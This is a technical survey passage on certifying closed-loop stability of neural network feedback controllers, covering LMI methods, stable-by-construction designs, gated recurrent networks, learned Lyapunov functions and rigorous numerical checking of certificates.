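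*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends a change of variables from Scherer and colleagues (1997) to neural controllers with memory. For fixed descriptions of the plant's uncertainty and the desired guarantee, the condition in the new variables has a solution exactly when some controller of this type satisfies the original condition with a positive definite P and positive multipliers. The method requires the controller to have as many hidden states as the plant has states, but it can have more neurons.

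Their guarantee is also broader. A loop is dissipative if a stored quantity S, which plays the part of the Lyapunov function, never grows by more than an agreed supply:

S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫ s(d, e) dt, integrated from 0 to T

Here d is a disturbance, e is an output that should stay small, and s is the supply rate. Setting s = 0, with S positive definite, gives stability. Setting s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖² limits the energy of e to γ² times that of d if the loop starts at rest. The plant may contain an unknown block that satisfies an integral quadratic constraint, as in the previous section.

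After each reinforcement-learning step, their algorithm checks whether the new weights already have a certificate and keeps them if they do. Otherwise, it uses the new unknowns to project onto the set that satisfies the certificate conditions, and extracts P and Λ from the result. Closeness in these unknowns doesn't imply closeness in the weights, so a second projection holds P and Λ fixed and finds the certified weights nearest to those the training step produced.

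Their controller is a recurrent implicit network. Its neurons may feed each other in a loop within a single time step, so the matrix D from the earlier standard form can be full. They compared four types of controller on two simulated plants, a pendulum and a cart carrying a flexible rod.

| Controller | Guarantee | Reward, pendulum | Reward, flexible rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent implicit network, unconstrained | none | highest | second |
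| Feedforward network, unconstrained | none | close to the highest | highest |
| Recurrent implicit network, dissipative | yes | comparable to the unconstrained networks | third, close to second |
| Linear controller with memory | yes | lowest | lowest |

This comparison includes the linear baseline that the six tasks lacked. On both plants, the certified network clearly outperformed the certified linear controller and performed only slightly worse than the unconstrained networks. The comparison used only five training runs per controller for the pendulum and three for the rod.

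The guarantee for the rod is that the gain from the disturbance to the state is below 1. Junnarkar and colleagues derived it from a model that treats the rod as rigid and adds an uncertainty block large enough to cover its bending.

The pendulum certificate is weaker than the simulated results suggest. The proof is in continuous time, but the simulation holds each command for 0.01 seconds. The simulation also clips the torque at 2 Nm, and the plant model in the proof omits this limit. The sector bound for sin θ holds only for angles up to 180 degrees, and the proof has no condition that keeps the pendulum within that range.

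### Controllers that are stable by construction

The projection could be dropped if every choice of parameters produced a stable loop. Junnarkar and colleagues cite two works by Ian Manchester and co-workers on this approach.

The first is the recurrent equilibrium network of Revay, Wang and Manchester, a recurrent implicit network with guaranteed stability. It computes its weights from free parameters so that an LMI for the network always holds. The basic idea is that XᵀX + εI is positive definite for any matrix X and any ε > 0, so training can change X freely. The guarantee covers only the network, not the closed loop it forms with the plant.

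The second, published by Wang, Barbara, Revay and Manchester in 2023, deals with the loop for linear plants. It builds on the Youla parameterisation, a classical description of all the controllers that stabilise a given plant. A conventional controller keeps an estimate x̂ of the plant state, and the network adds a correction q to its command:

x̂⁺ = A_G x̂ + B_G u + L(y − C_G x̂), u = −Kx̂ + q

L and K are fixed gains from a standard design. The network's only input is the prediction error y − C_G x̂. Subtracting the estimate from the true state gives

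e⁺ = (A_G − LC_G)e, with e = x − x̂

The command cancels out, so the network can't influence its own input. The prediction error decays whatever the network does. If the network produces a decaying output from a decaying input, q decays too, and the loop converges.

Ordinary gradient descent is then enough for training, with no semidefinite program to solve after each step. On a known linear plant, the method in principle loses little performance, because it searches over all stabilising nonlinear controllers, as the paper's title states.

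But the cancellation needs an exact model. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with K = 0.9 and L = 1, and let the network be a plain gain, q = 5(y − x̂). If the model is exact, the eigenvalues of the loop are 0.3 and 0.2. If the true coefficient is 1.3, the estimation error depends on x again:

e⁺ = 0.2e + 0.1x

This connects the network's output back to its input, and the largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.07, so the loop diverges. Without the network's correction, the loop would converge. Limiting the network's gain restores the guarantee but also limits how much the network can improve on the conventional controller.

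### Bounding the layer norms

Limiting the norm of each layer during training takes less computation. If the activation slopes don't exceed 1, the product of the norms then bounds how strongly the network can amplify its input. Junnarkar and colleagues list such work among the methods that need little or no knowledge of the plant.

Using such a bound to prove stability still requires knowing the plant. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the gain of the plant times the gain of the controller is below 1. The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u has a gain of 2, so the network may amplify its input by any factor below 0.5. For the linear rule u = kx, this permits values of k between −0.5 and 0.5, although the loop is stable for k between −1.5 and 0.5. Excluding the other stable values matters little here, because k = −0.5, at the edge of the permitted range, would already bring the plant to rest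 in one step.

The approach fails for an unstable plant. For example, the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has no finite gain, and stabilising it requires a controller gain greater than 0.2 in magnitude. A tight norm bound can rule out every stabilising controller, and loosening the bound to admit them does not guarantee that the loop is stable.

### Training on sampled states first

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* introduces the LMI only when the network is nearly trained. The method was developed for observers, which estimate a plant's state and the disturbances acting on it, but an appendix adapts it to the controllers of Gu and colleagues.

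In the first stage, training draws a set of joint states and penalises each one where V doesn't fall fast enough. For a controller, the penalty at a state ζ is

max(0, V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ) + δ)

where δ is a small positive margin. Its average over the samples is added to the ordinary task objective. Evaluating it takes one step of the loop per sample, so this stage needs no solver.

The second stage imposes the LMI. For observers, gradient descent lowers the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix until it is negative. For controllers, the appendix proposes the projection of Gu and colleagues, starting from the pre-trained weights.

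The theory for the first stage concerns observers. If V falls by at least the margin at a sampled state, it also falls on a ball around that state, because a network with limited slope can't change its output abruptly. With enough successful samples, these balls cover a chosen domain with probability close to 1. But the number of balls needed grows quickly with the dimension. In the cart-pole loop, where the joint state has 20 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about a million. The sampled condition also can't hold close to the equilibrium, since V and its change both go to zero there while the margin stays fixed, so the coverage result applies only to domains that leave out a neighbourhood of that point. The final certificate comes from the LMI and doesn't depend on the coverage result.

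The paper tested three ways to train a 576-neuron observer for the experimental X-29 aircraft. A direct LMI solver failed at this size.

| Training | Time (s) | Estimation error (m) | LMI satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled states only | 99.5 | 1.03 | not imposed |
| LMI penalty only | 2,210 | 0.27 | yes |
| Sampled states, then LMI penalty | 895 | 0.22 | yes |

The pre-training cut the time by 60% and slightly reduced the error. None of the experiments involved training a recurrent controller, and the paper calls for separate closed-loop tests of that extension. The paper also doesn't prove that the second stage will succeed, so training can run to the end without producing a certificate. The projection method of Gu and colleagues, in contrast, has a certified controller after every round.

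### Implicit networks without memory

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, also certify after training, but they return to training if the certificate fails. Their controller has no memory. It recomputes its vector of neuron outputs η from the current measurement at every step:

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d

Because η appears on both sides, the equation may have no solution or several. For example, the single ReLU neuron η = max(0, 2η + c) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when c = −1 and none when c = 1. A unique solution exists for every measurement if the absolute values of the entries in each row of W add up to less than 1. The algorithm restores this condition after every gradient step by projecting each row separately, which takes little computation.

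Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so finding P and Λ is again an LMI problem. If no solution is found, training resumes with a penalty on the LMI's largest eigenvalue, a tighter limit on W, a different architecture, or a certified linear controller as the starting point. Calafiore and El Ghaoui accept a controller only after it passes an LMI test or a separate check over a bounded region. They call the search for a controller heuristic because it may never find one that passes.

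A second LMI certifies performance. It adds the running cost to the Lyapunov condition:

βV(x⁺) − V(x) + xᵀQx + uᵀRu ≤ 0

where Q and R weight the state and the command, and β, at most 1, discounts later costs. Summing over all steps bounds the total discounted cost from x(0) by V(x(0)). A stability certificate alone gives no such bound for a chosen cost.

They also prove that a neural controller can beat every linear one, including linear controllers with memory, on the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u. The command must stay within ±1, the starting state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the cost is the discounted sum of x². A linear controller's first command has the form d + κx. To respect the limit from every starting state, it needs |d| + |κ| ≤ 1, so from x = 1 it can do no better than reach 0.5, and from x = 0.5 it reaches 0.25 at best if it treats both directions alike. The expected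 cost is therefore at least 1/3 + β/12. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute

u = −sat(1.5x)

which brings the state to zero in one step from |x| ≤ 2/3 and in two steps from the rest of the interval. Its expected cost is 1/3 + β/36, at least β/18 less. With β = 1, the reduction is at least 13%. The advantage also survives a small penalty on u², with a weight of up to about 0.195 for β = 1.

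The gap between the network and the linear controllers depends on what counts as linear. The winning network is a linear controller with a gain of 1.5 whose command is clipped at the limit. It doesn't count as linear here, because linear controllers in the comparison may never command more than the motor can deliver. But an engineer could connect a plain gain of 1.5 to a motor that clips the command, and it would perform exactly as well. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also note that their networks can't beat the best nonlinear feedback rule, since every such network is a nonlinear feedback rule.

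The example measures the whole state, so the controller doesn't need memory. When the sensors measure only part of the state, an implicit network without memory, like any other static controller, can't use past measurements to estimate the rest.

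## Large networks and gated recurrent networks

Recurrent controllers are harder to certify than feedforward ones. If the network is wide, the solver can run out of time or memory. The linear matrix inequalities can also be infeasible even though the closed loop is stable. The widely used LSTM and GRU networks don't fit the standard form because they multiply signals by each other.

### How the number of unknowns grows

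In a controller without memory, each neuron adds only a multiplier to the LMI. For a plant with two states, P has three free entries however wide the network is. In a plain recurrent network, every neuron's output is also a hidden state, so P grows with the width. The table counts the unknowns for a two-state plant when only the sector constraint is used.

| Neurons | Unknowns without memory | Entries of P, recurrent | All unknowns, recurrent |
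|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 | 171 | 187 |
| 128 | 131 | 8,515 | 8,643 |
| 1,024 | 1,027 | 526,851 | 527,875 |

Gu and colleagues estimate that computing time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. If so, widening the recurrent network from 16 to 128 neurons multiplies the time by about 100,000. A problem that takes 0.1 seconds at width 16 would take almost three hours at width 128 and about 70 years at width 1,024. Interior-point solvers, the usual kind, also typically store a matrix with a row and a column for every unknown, which takes about 0.6 GB of memory at width 128 and 2.2 TB at width 1,024. The machine that Gu and colleagues used had 64 GB.

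A controller can, however, have fewer hidden states than neurons, as the controller class of Gu and colleagues allows. With 2 hidden states and 1,024 neurons, a controller has only four joint states on this plant, so P has 10 independent entries and the LMI has 1,034 unknowns. The dissipative controllers of Junnarkar and colleagues are also built this way, with one hidden state per plant state.

### Sizes certified so far

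| Network | Plant states | Method | Time or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller without memory, 64 neurons | 2 | LMI with an uncertain plant | 0.54 s |
| Controller without memory, 64 neurons | 4 | LMI, sector | 0.88 s |
| Controller without memory, 64 neurons | 4 | LMI, sector and off-by-one | 124 s |
| Recurrent controller, 16 hidden states and 16 neurons | 2 to 4 | LMI in every training round | tens of minutes |
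| Recurrent controller, 20 hidden states and 20 neurons | 20 | LMI in every training round | tens of minutes |
| Observer, 9 neurons | 4 | Direct LMI solver | under 1 s |
| Observer, 128 neurons | 4 | Direct LMI solver | infeasible |
| Observer, 576 neurons | 4 | Direct LMI solver | failed |
| Observer, 576 neurons | 4 | Gradient descent after pre-training | 895 s |

The first three rows come from pendulum and vehicle experiments by Zhang and Xu and by Pauli and colleagues. The recurrent controllers come from Gu and colleagues, and the times listed for them cover whole training runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The observers come from *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*.

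The largest certified recurrent controller among the works discussed here is the one for the power grid, which has 20 hidden states and 20 neurons. Its joint state has 40 entries, so the symmetric matrix P has 820 distinct entries. La Bella and colleagues certified a somewhat larger recurrent loop in their pH study, with 50 network states, but the network was the plant model and the controller was linear.

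The observer results may mix two kinds of failure. "Infeasible" normally means that the solver found the conditions contradictory, which suggests conservatism or unsuitable weights. A failed run at 576 neurons, by contrast, doesn't show whether a certificate exists. Gradient descent changed the weights during the 895-second search, so that time doesn't measure how long it takes to certify a finished network.

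The same paper gives some evidence on whether larger networks perform better. It compares observers of different sizes on a heavily perturbed aircraft model, with 100 runs each. Among runs in which the aircraft's state stayed within a set distance of zero, the mean tracking error fell from 0.205 m with a linear observer to 0.012 m with 576 neurons. But the share of such runs rose only from 49% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

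### Ways to reduce the computation

Gradient descent on the LMI's largest eigenvalue avoids the huge matrix that interior-point solvers store. For a network with fixed weights, this eigenvalue is a convex function of P and Λ, so every local minimum is global, although the search may converge slowly. At width 1,024 with a two-state plant, the LMI itself has only 2,050 rows, and an ordinary computer can find its largest eigenvalue in seconds. The observer paper shows that the approach works for a 576-neuron network without memory, but it has not been tested on recurrent controllers.

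In a deep controller without memory, each layer exchanges signals only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the LMI's matrix are zero. The large inequality can therefore be split into smaller ones that each contain the plant state and two neighbouring layers. With ten layers of 50 neurons and a two-state plant, nine matrices of 102 rows replace one of 502. Factorising all nine takes about a thirteenth of the arithmetic needed for the full matrix, though the split adds unknowns where the smaller matrices overlap.

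A wide, plain recurrent network gains little from this split, because every neuron can feed every other one at the next step and P couples them all. The split is more promising for a deep network with a small memory. None of the works discussed here demonstrates it on a recurrent control loop.

A designer can also replace the trained network with a smaller one. Gu and colleagues hope that low-dimensional structure in most large problems will keep the networks small. But a certificate for the smaller network doesn't cover the original, so the designer must either deploy the smaller network or bound the difference between the two and include it as an uncertainty block, as for errors in the plant model.

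### Incremental stability with a nearly diagonal P

Restricting P reduces the computation for recurrent loops directly. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2023), in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider systems in which each state is either a linear combination of the previous states and inputs or an activation function of one. A linear plant with a plain recurrent controller has this form. If the activation slopes are at most 1 in size, their condition is

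MᵀPM − P ≺ 0, with M = A + BC

where M is the loop matrix with every neuron linear. P may have a full block for the plant states but must be diagonal for the hidden states, with no entries that link them to the plant.

The restriction on P makes it possible to replace each neuron with a linear function in the proof. For any two trajectories of the same loop, the difference between a neuron's two outputs is never larger than the difference between its two inputs. A diagonal entry of P multiplies the square of this difference, so making the neuron linear can only increase V. An off-diagonal entry would multiply the differences of two states, and their product can have either sign.

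The condition guarantees incremental input-to-state stability, which means that the distance between any two trajectories stays below the sum of two terms. The first depends on the initial distance and decays to zero over time. The second depends on the largest difference between the inputs, which in a control loop may be disturbances or reference signals. If both trajectories receive the same input, they converge, so the effect of the controller's initial memory fades.

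For a two-state plant and 1,024 hidden states, this P has 1,027 free entries instead of 526,851, and the condition needs no separate multipliers. The two-state loop worked out earlier satisfies this condition with P = I, so that certificate also proves incremental stability.

But the condition is never easier to satisfy than the sector LMI. Any P that meets it also solves the sector LMI for ρ = 1, with the diagonal entries for the hidden states as the multipliers. And it excludes some loops that a full P can certify in a region. In the earlier example with an unstable plant,

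x⁺ = 1.2x − ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.8x − 0.6ξ)

x first grows by 20% if the memory starts empty. A diagonal P gives V = px² + qξ², which therefore rises at once, however small x is. The regional certificate for this loop relied on the product xξ in V, which told it that the stored command was about to push x back.

Older conditions are stricter still. One is the norm test from the introduction, ‖W‖ < 1, which is also common for echo state networks, whose recurrent connections are sparse and random. For example, a network with two hidden states and W with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) fails this test because ‖W‖ is about 2.1, but it satisfies the condition of D'Amico and colleagues with the diagonal matrix P = diag(1, 16). They also prove that every network that passes the norm test satisfies their condition.

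They also compare it with a test for networks whose memory consists of the last N inputs and outputs. For a one-layer network of this type, with output weights W₀, input weights W_φ and slopes of at most 1, the older test requires

‖W₀‖‖W_φ‖ < 1/√N

The limit falls as the memory gets longer. In the example with N = 2, the product is 0.88, above the limit of 0.71, so the older test fails, but the new condition has a solution.

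*Data-based control design for nonlinear systems with recurrent neural network-based controllers* (D'Amico, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) uses the condition to design controllers. It combines the condition with virtual reference feedback tuning, which fits a controller to recorded data so that the loop imitates a desired response. For echo state controllers, the design reduces to an LMI that takes little computation to solve. The stability condition still needs a model of the plant, although the tuning method alone does not.

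### Why a failed search does not show instability

When a solver finds no P, it has ruled out a proof of one particular kind. A small loop shows how much this depends on the kind of proof:

ξ₁⁺ = tanh(a(ξ₁ − ξ₂)), ξ₂⁺ = tanh(a(ξ₁ − ξ₂))

Both states are equal after one step, so both are zero after two, for any gain a.

| Method | Proves convergence for positive a |
|---|---|
| Norm of the weight matrix below 1 | below 0.5 |
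| Diagonal P, condition of D'Amico and colleagues | below 0.5 |
| Full P with the sector constraint | below 1 |
| Full P, with a slope constraint linking the neurons | any |

The sector constraint fails at a = 1 because it allows one neuron to respond fully while the other outputs nothing, as in the earlier loop with two identical neurons.

More neurons create more opportunities for such mismatches. Suppose that n neurons all receive the same input v and that their output weights are random, with mean zero and variance 1/n. If all the neurons are linear, their contributions largely cancel, and the sum is typically about as large as v. The sector constraint also allows every neuron with a positive weight to output v while the others output zero. The sum then grows to about 0.4√n times v, or 1.6v for 16 neurons and 12.8v for 1,024. Tighter constraints can exclude much of this mismatch, but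 they have drawbacks of their own.

Depth can make the error grow faster. Suppose each of ten layers repeats the earlier pair of neurons, which share an input and have output weights of 1 and −2. The real signal never grows, but the sector constraint allows the first neuron in each pair to output zero while the second responds fully. After ten layers, the constraint allows a signal 1,024 times as large as the input.

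Even a perfect description of the neurons may not be enough, because a quadratic V has the same value at ζ and −ζ. The loop

x⁺ = −0.25x − 1.75 max(0, x)

contains one ReLU neuron. It maps 1 to −2, then to 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and it converges from every starting state. But in one dimension every quadratic V has the form px², which quadruples in the first step, so no quadratic certificate exists. The function

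V(x) = |x| + 2 max(0, x)

does work. It falls from 3 to 2 in the first step and to 1.5 in the second, and it decreases from every nonzero state.

A large ReLU network can follow a different linear rule in each of many regions, and a quadratic certificate requires one ellipsoid that shrinks under all of them. A neural-network Lyapunov function V can have a different slope in each region.

### Why gates do not fit the standard form

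LSTM stands for long short-term memory and GRU for gated recurrent unit. Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step to decide how much of a signal to let through. A GRU without biases has the form

z = σ(W_z y + U_z ξ), f = σ(W_f y + U_f ξ)

ξ⁺ = z ⊙ ξ + (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(W y + U(f ⊙ ξ))

where σ is the logistic sigmoid and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate z decides how much of the old memory to keep, and the reset gate f decides how much of it enters the new value.

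In the standard form, each nonlinear function takes one input, a weighted sum of other signals. Each entry of the product z ⊙ ξ depends on two numbers, the memory and the gate, so its graph is not a curve that could lie in a sector.

One way around this is to treat the gate as an unknown gain within a known range. If z lies between 0.1 and 0.9, then zξ lies between 0.1ξ and 0.9ξ, which is a sector constraint. Doing this separately for each product can lose too much, however. Consider a single unit without a reset gate:

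ξ⁺ = zξ + (1 − z) tanh(0.5ξ)

The state shrinks to at most 95% of its size per step, because the two weights add up to 1. If the analysis treats z and 1 − z as independent gains of up to 0.9, it allows growth by a factor of 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35.

Rearranging the equation keeps the link between the weights. With w = tanh(0.5ξ) and q = z(ξ − w), the unit becomes ξ⁺ = w + q, and only one product remains. It satisfies

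(q − 0.1(ξ − w))(0.9(ξ − w) − q) ≥ 0

Now V = ξ² works as a Lyapunov function, with a weight of 3 on this constraint and 1.5 on w(0.5ξ − w) ≥ 0. The certificate holds for every gate that stays between 0.1 and 0.9, no matter how the gate depends on the memory and the measurements. A proof for a complete GRU needs another constraint for each reset gate and must also show that the gates stay in their assumed ranges.

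### Stability conditions for GRU and LSTM networks

Most theory on gated networks bounds the network's memory directly instead of using the standard form. La Bella and colleagues attribute conditions for input-to-state or incremental stability of LSTM and GRU networks to Bonassi and co-workers. A short calculation gives simple conditions of this type.

Measure ξ by its largest entry and each weight matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, and write f̄ and z̄ for the largest values the gates can take. When the measurements are zero, the new value in a GRU is at most f̄‖U‖ times as large as the old memory. The next memory is a weighted average of the two, so it shrinks if

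f̄‖U‖ < 1

Nonzero measurements add at most a term proportional to their size, which gives input-to-state stability.

Incremental stability also has to account for two copies of the network whose gates differ. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.25, and old memory and new value differ by at most 2 if the memory starts within ±1. The resulting condition is

‖U‖(f̄ + 0.25‖U_f‖) + 0.5‖U_z‖/(1 − z̄) < 1

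Even if U is zero, ‖U_z‖ must be below 0.2 when z̄ = 0.9 and below 0.02 when z̄ = 0.99. A network whose update gate depends on its hidden state will often fail this test.

An LSTM carries two memory vectors, c and h:

c⁺ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ tanh(W y + U h), h⁺ = o ⊙ tanh(c⁺)

Here the forget gate f decides how much of c to keep, i how much new information to add, and o how much of the result to pass on. By the same argument, both vectors decay under zero measurements if

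f̄ + īō‖U‖ < 1

If f̄ = 0.95, a stored value may take 13 or 14 steps to halve, and īō‖U‖ must be below 0.05. The test therefore tightly limits the recurrent weights in networks with the longest memory, and long memory is the usual reason for choosing an LSTM.

The bounds on the gates require a limit on the measurements, because a large enough measurement can push a gate arbitrarily close to 1. When engineers fit a network to recorded data, they can get this limit from the data. In a control loop, however, assuming a limit means assuming part of what the proof should establish.

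These conditions also cover only the network, not the closed loop. In earlier work on LSTM controllers, D'Amico and co-workers ensured the stability of the controller itself but left the closed loop to later research. D'Amico and colleagues then solved the closed-loop problem for echo state controllers. None of the works discussed here certifies the closed loop of a trained LSTM or GRU controller.

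Boundedness is a weaker property that is easy to prove. Since ξ⁺ is a weighted average of the old memory and a value between −1 and 1, a GRU memory that starts within ±1 stays there whatever the network's weights. If the plant is linear and stable without control, the bounded commands keep the whole loop bounded, though it may oscillate forever.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

Training can also search for V itself. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller together with either a quadratic V or one of the form

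V(ζ) = |N(ζ) − N(ζ\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(ζ − ζ\*)‖₁

where N is a neural network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. This V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else for any weights, so only its decrease remains to be proved. The function that certified the one-neuron loop above has this form, with N(x) = 2 max(0, x).

The method uses a box around the equilibrium and a level c. At every state in the box where V is below c, V must fall by a fixed fraction in the next step and the next state must stay in the box. If this holds, the set of these states is forward invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

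Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box, then took the largest level set that fits inside it. For x⁺ = 0.9x in the plane, with V = x₁² + x₂² and the square box [−1, 1]², those methods certify the unit disc. The new check certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger. The difference matters more for a quadrotor in a vertical plane. When training required V to decrease throughout the quadrotor's box, a search for violations always found some, so training could not succeed.

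The verifier is α,β-CROWN. It repeatedly splits the box, a form of branch and bound, which can be slow. Training therefore uses a faster search that follows gradients to states where the conditions fail and adds them to the training data. The full check runs only after training.

| Loop | Dimensions of the joint state | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 s |
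| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

For the pendulum with only its angle measured, the motor could deliver just a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The lidar loop has a nonlinear plant and sensor readings that cut off at 5 m. The basic LMI would need a separate bound for each such nonlinearity.

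Yang and colleagues timed their branch-and-bound verifier against mixed-integer programming, which also splits the problem into cases. On networks trained by the older method, the two were about equally fast for low-dimensional loops. For a cart-pole, branch and bound took 129 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 448. For a planar aircraft, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. Yang and colleagues also found that the older implementation had skipped parts of the aircraft's box.

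A direct comparison with LMI methods is harder. The LMI took 0.54 seconds for a pendulum controller with 64 neurons, compared with 33 seconds here, but the pendulums and controllers differ, and the LMI used a linearized plant. The dimensions are more informative than the run times. Gu and colleagues certified a loop with 40 joint states, whereas Yang and colleagues call their eight dimensions moderate and name dimension as the main limit.

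The difficulty of branch and bound depends less on the width of the network than on the number of states whose ranges it has to split. When the controllers verified this way lack full state measurements, their only memory is an estimate of the plant state, so the joint state is twice the size of the plant state. A plain recurrent controller instead adds all its hidden states, which brings the cart-pole loop to 20 dimensions, too many to split finely. Gates are a smaller obstacle for branch and bound than for an LMI, because the verifier can in principle bound a product of two signals like any other operation.

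Later work has mostly improved the form of V or the verifier. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier studies chose networks their verifiers could handle, often with only two layers. It tightens the bounds with second and third derivatives, which speeds up branch and bound on graphics processors. It also requires V to decrease under every allowed disturbance. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction and enlarges the certified region after training without changing the weights. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

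The check is hardest near the equilibrium, where V barely changes and even a small error in the bounds makes the result inconclusive. Yang and colleagues therefore make the verifier place cuts through the equilibrium. Li and colleagues check that V decreases between two of its levels, which leaves out a small core around the equilibrium. This shows that trajectories enter the core, but not that they converge to the equilibrium. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of an earlier method for high-dimensional systems.

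A separate argument can cover the region near the equilibrium. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a controller that holds an iron ball in a magnetic field, a plant with three states. The program dReal, which either proves a formula over a whole region or searches for a counterexample, checks the Lyapunov conditions away from the equilibrium, and an analysis of the linearized closed loop covers a small ball of states around it. The Lyapunov function V also decreases on a set larger than the certified one, which the paper presents as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger. That is plausible but unproven, since a trajectory can leave such a set while V is still decreasing.

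## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. Anyone with P, the multipliers Λ and the loop's matrices can repeat the proof without a solver. The first step is to check the resting point, because every later check uses distances measured from it.

### The resting point

Computing one step of the loop from the claimed equilibrium is a way to check it. If any plant or hidden state changes, the equilibrium is somewhere else. Suppose someone certifies the two-state loop from earlier at zero but forgets the hidden unit's bias of 0.3. Starting from zero, ξ jumps to 0.29 in one step. Solving the LMI can't expose the mistake, because the bias doesn't appear in A, B or C. In operation, the plant settles at x = 0.15 instead of zero. The mistake is more serious with a regional certificate, because the local sectors are centred on the wrong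 point.

Sensor offsets act like biases. In the pendulum tasks of Gu and colleagues, the software divides the measured angle by 0.15 before passing it to the network. A sensor that reads 0.01 radians too high therefore shifts the network's input by 0.067.

Another useful check is to linearize the loop at this point, using each neuron's actual slope there. If any eigenvalue exceeds the certified ρ in absolute value, the certificate is wrong. In continuous time, every eigenvalue must instead have a negative real part. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives −7.4789 as the largest real part for the magnetic-ball controller mentioned earlier, so that controller passes by a wide margin.

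### The inequality after rounding

Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and stop once the remaining constraint violation is below a tolerance, commonly around 10⁻⁸. A reported margin of 10⁻⁹ therefore does not by itself prove that the matrix inequality holds.

A small P can hide a serious violation of the matrix inequality. For the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.2x, the condition is 0.44P ≤ 0 with P > 0, which has no solution. But P = 10⁻⁹ violates the inequality by only 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a solver may accept it. Dividing P and Λ by the smallest eigenvalue of P exposes the problem by raising the violation to 0.44. On the same scale, the two-state example with P = I satisfies its inequality with a margin of about 0.29.

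False results of this kind have been published. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, shows that a polynomial with 28 coefficients, published as an invariant for a short program with two variables, is not one. In an earlier talk, *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, Roux (2022) says that numerical optimisation can give incorrect results "without warning". *Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation* (2012) reports that, at the time, nobody had proved that implementations of LMI solvers were backward stable, meaning that their output exactly solves a problem close to the given one. It was also hard to tell how sensitive a given LMI was to small changes.

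One precaution is to give the solver a stricter condition than the proof needs. Yin and colleagues suggest requiring the matrix to be at most −10⁻⁶ times the identity instead of just negative. Too large a margin can leave the solver with no solution, as *Breaking Dense Structures* (2015) notes for Lyapunov functions of systems that switch between modes. The result still needs checking because the solver may fail to meet the stricter condition too.

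*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists three ways to make such results sound: solving with validated error bounds, checking the answer symbolically afterwards, and solving in infinite precision. The last works only for small problems. For a stability LMI, checking afterwards is especially easy because P and Λ don't have to satisfy any equations exactly. One can round them to short decimals, set any slightly negative multiplier to zero, and test the rounded values. If they pass, the certificate is valid regardless of the solver's accuracy.

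Exact fractions are enough to check a certificate for a small loop. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks semidefiniteness through principal minors, the determinants of submatrices that keep the same rows and columns, which takes only addition and multiplication. Checking a strict inequality takes less computation than checking a non-strict one. For a 36 × 36 matrix, the size in the cart-pole task, strict definiteness requires checking 36 leading minors, while semidefiniteness requires checking all of the about 69 billion principal minors.

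For larger matrices there is a fast test that is just as rigorous. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes a positive definite matrix as RᵀR with R triangular. Computing R involves square roots, and the calculation breaks down if one of them would be of a negative number. Rounding could hide such a breakdown, so the test goes as follows:

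1. Change the sign of the LMI's matrix, so that it should be positive definite.
2. Compute an upper bound on the effect of all rounding errors in the factorisation.
3. Subtract this bound from every diagonal entry.
4. Run an ordinary floating-point Cholesky factorisation.

Rump's test subtracts a small amount from each diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix, then attempts a Cholesky factorization in floating-point arithmetic. If the factorization runs to completion, the original matrix is positive definite. For a 36 × 36 matrix with diagonal entries near 1, the amount to subtract is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. The entries of the LMI's matrix also carry rounding errors, since they come from products such as AᵀPA. Interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds for each entry, and the test covers every matrix within those bounds if a second amount, which accounts for the width of the intervals, is also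 subtracted from the diagonal.

A failed test can mean that the margin is too small to decide. To check whether the certificate is false, one can add a suitable error bound to the diagonal instead and repeat the factorisation. If it still breaks down, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and the certificate is false for this P and Λ.

Rump's test verifies only strict definiteness, because an arbitrarily small change to a singular semidefinite matrix can make it no longer semidefinite. The theorems of Gu and colleagues use non-strict inequalities, so if their solver returns a solution on the boundary, the test can't confirm it.

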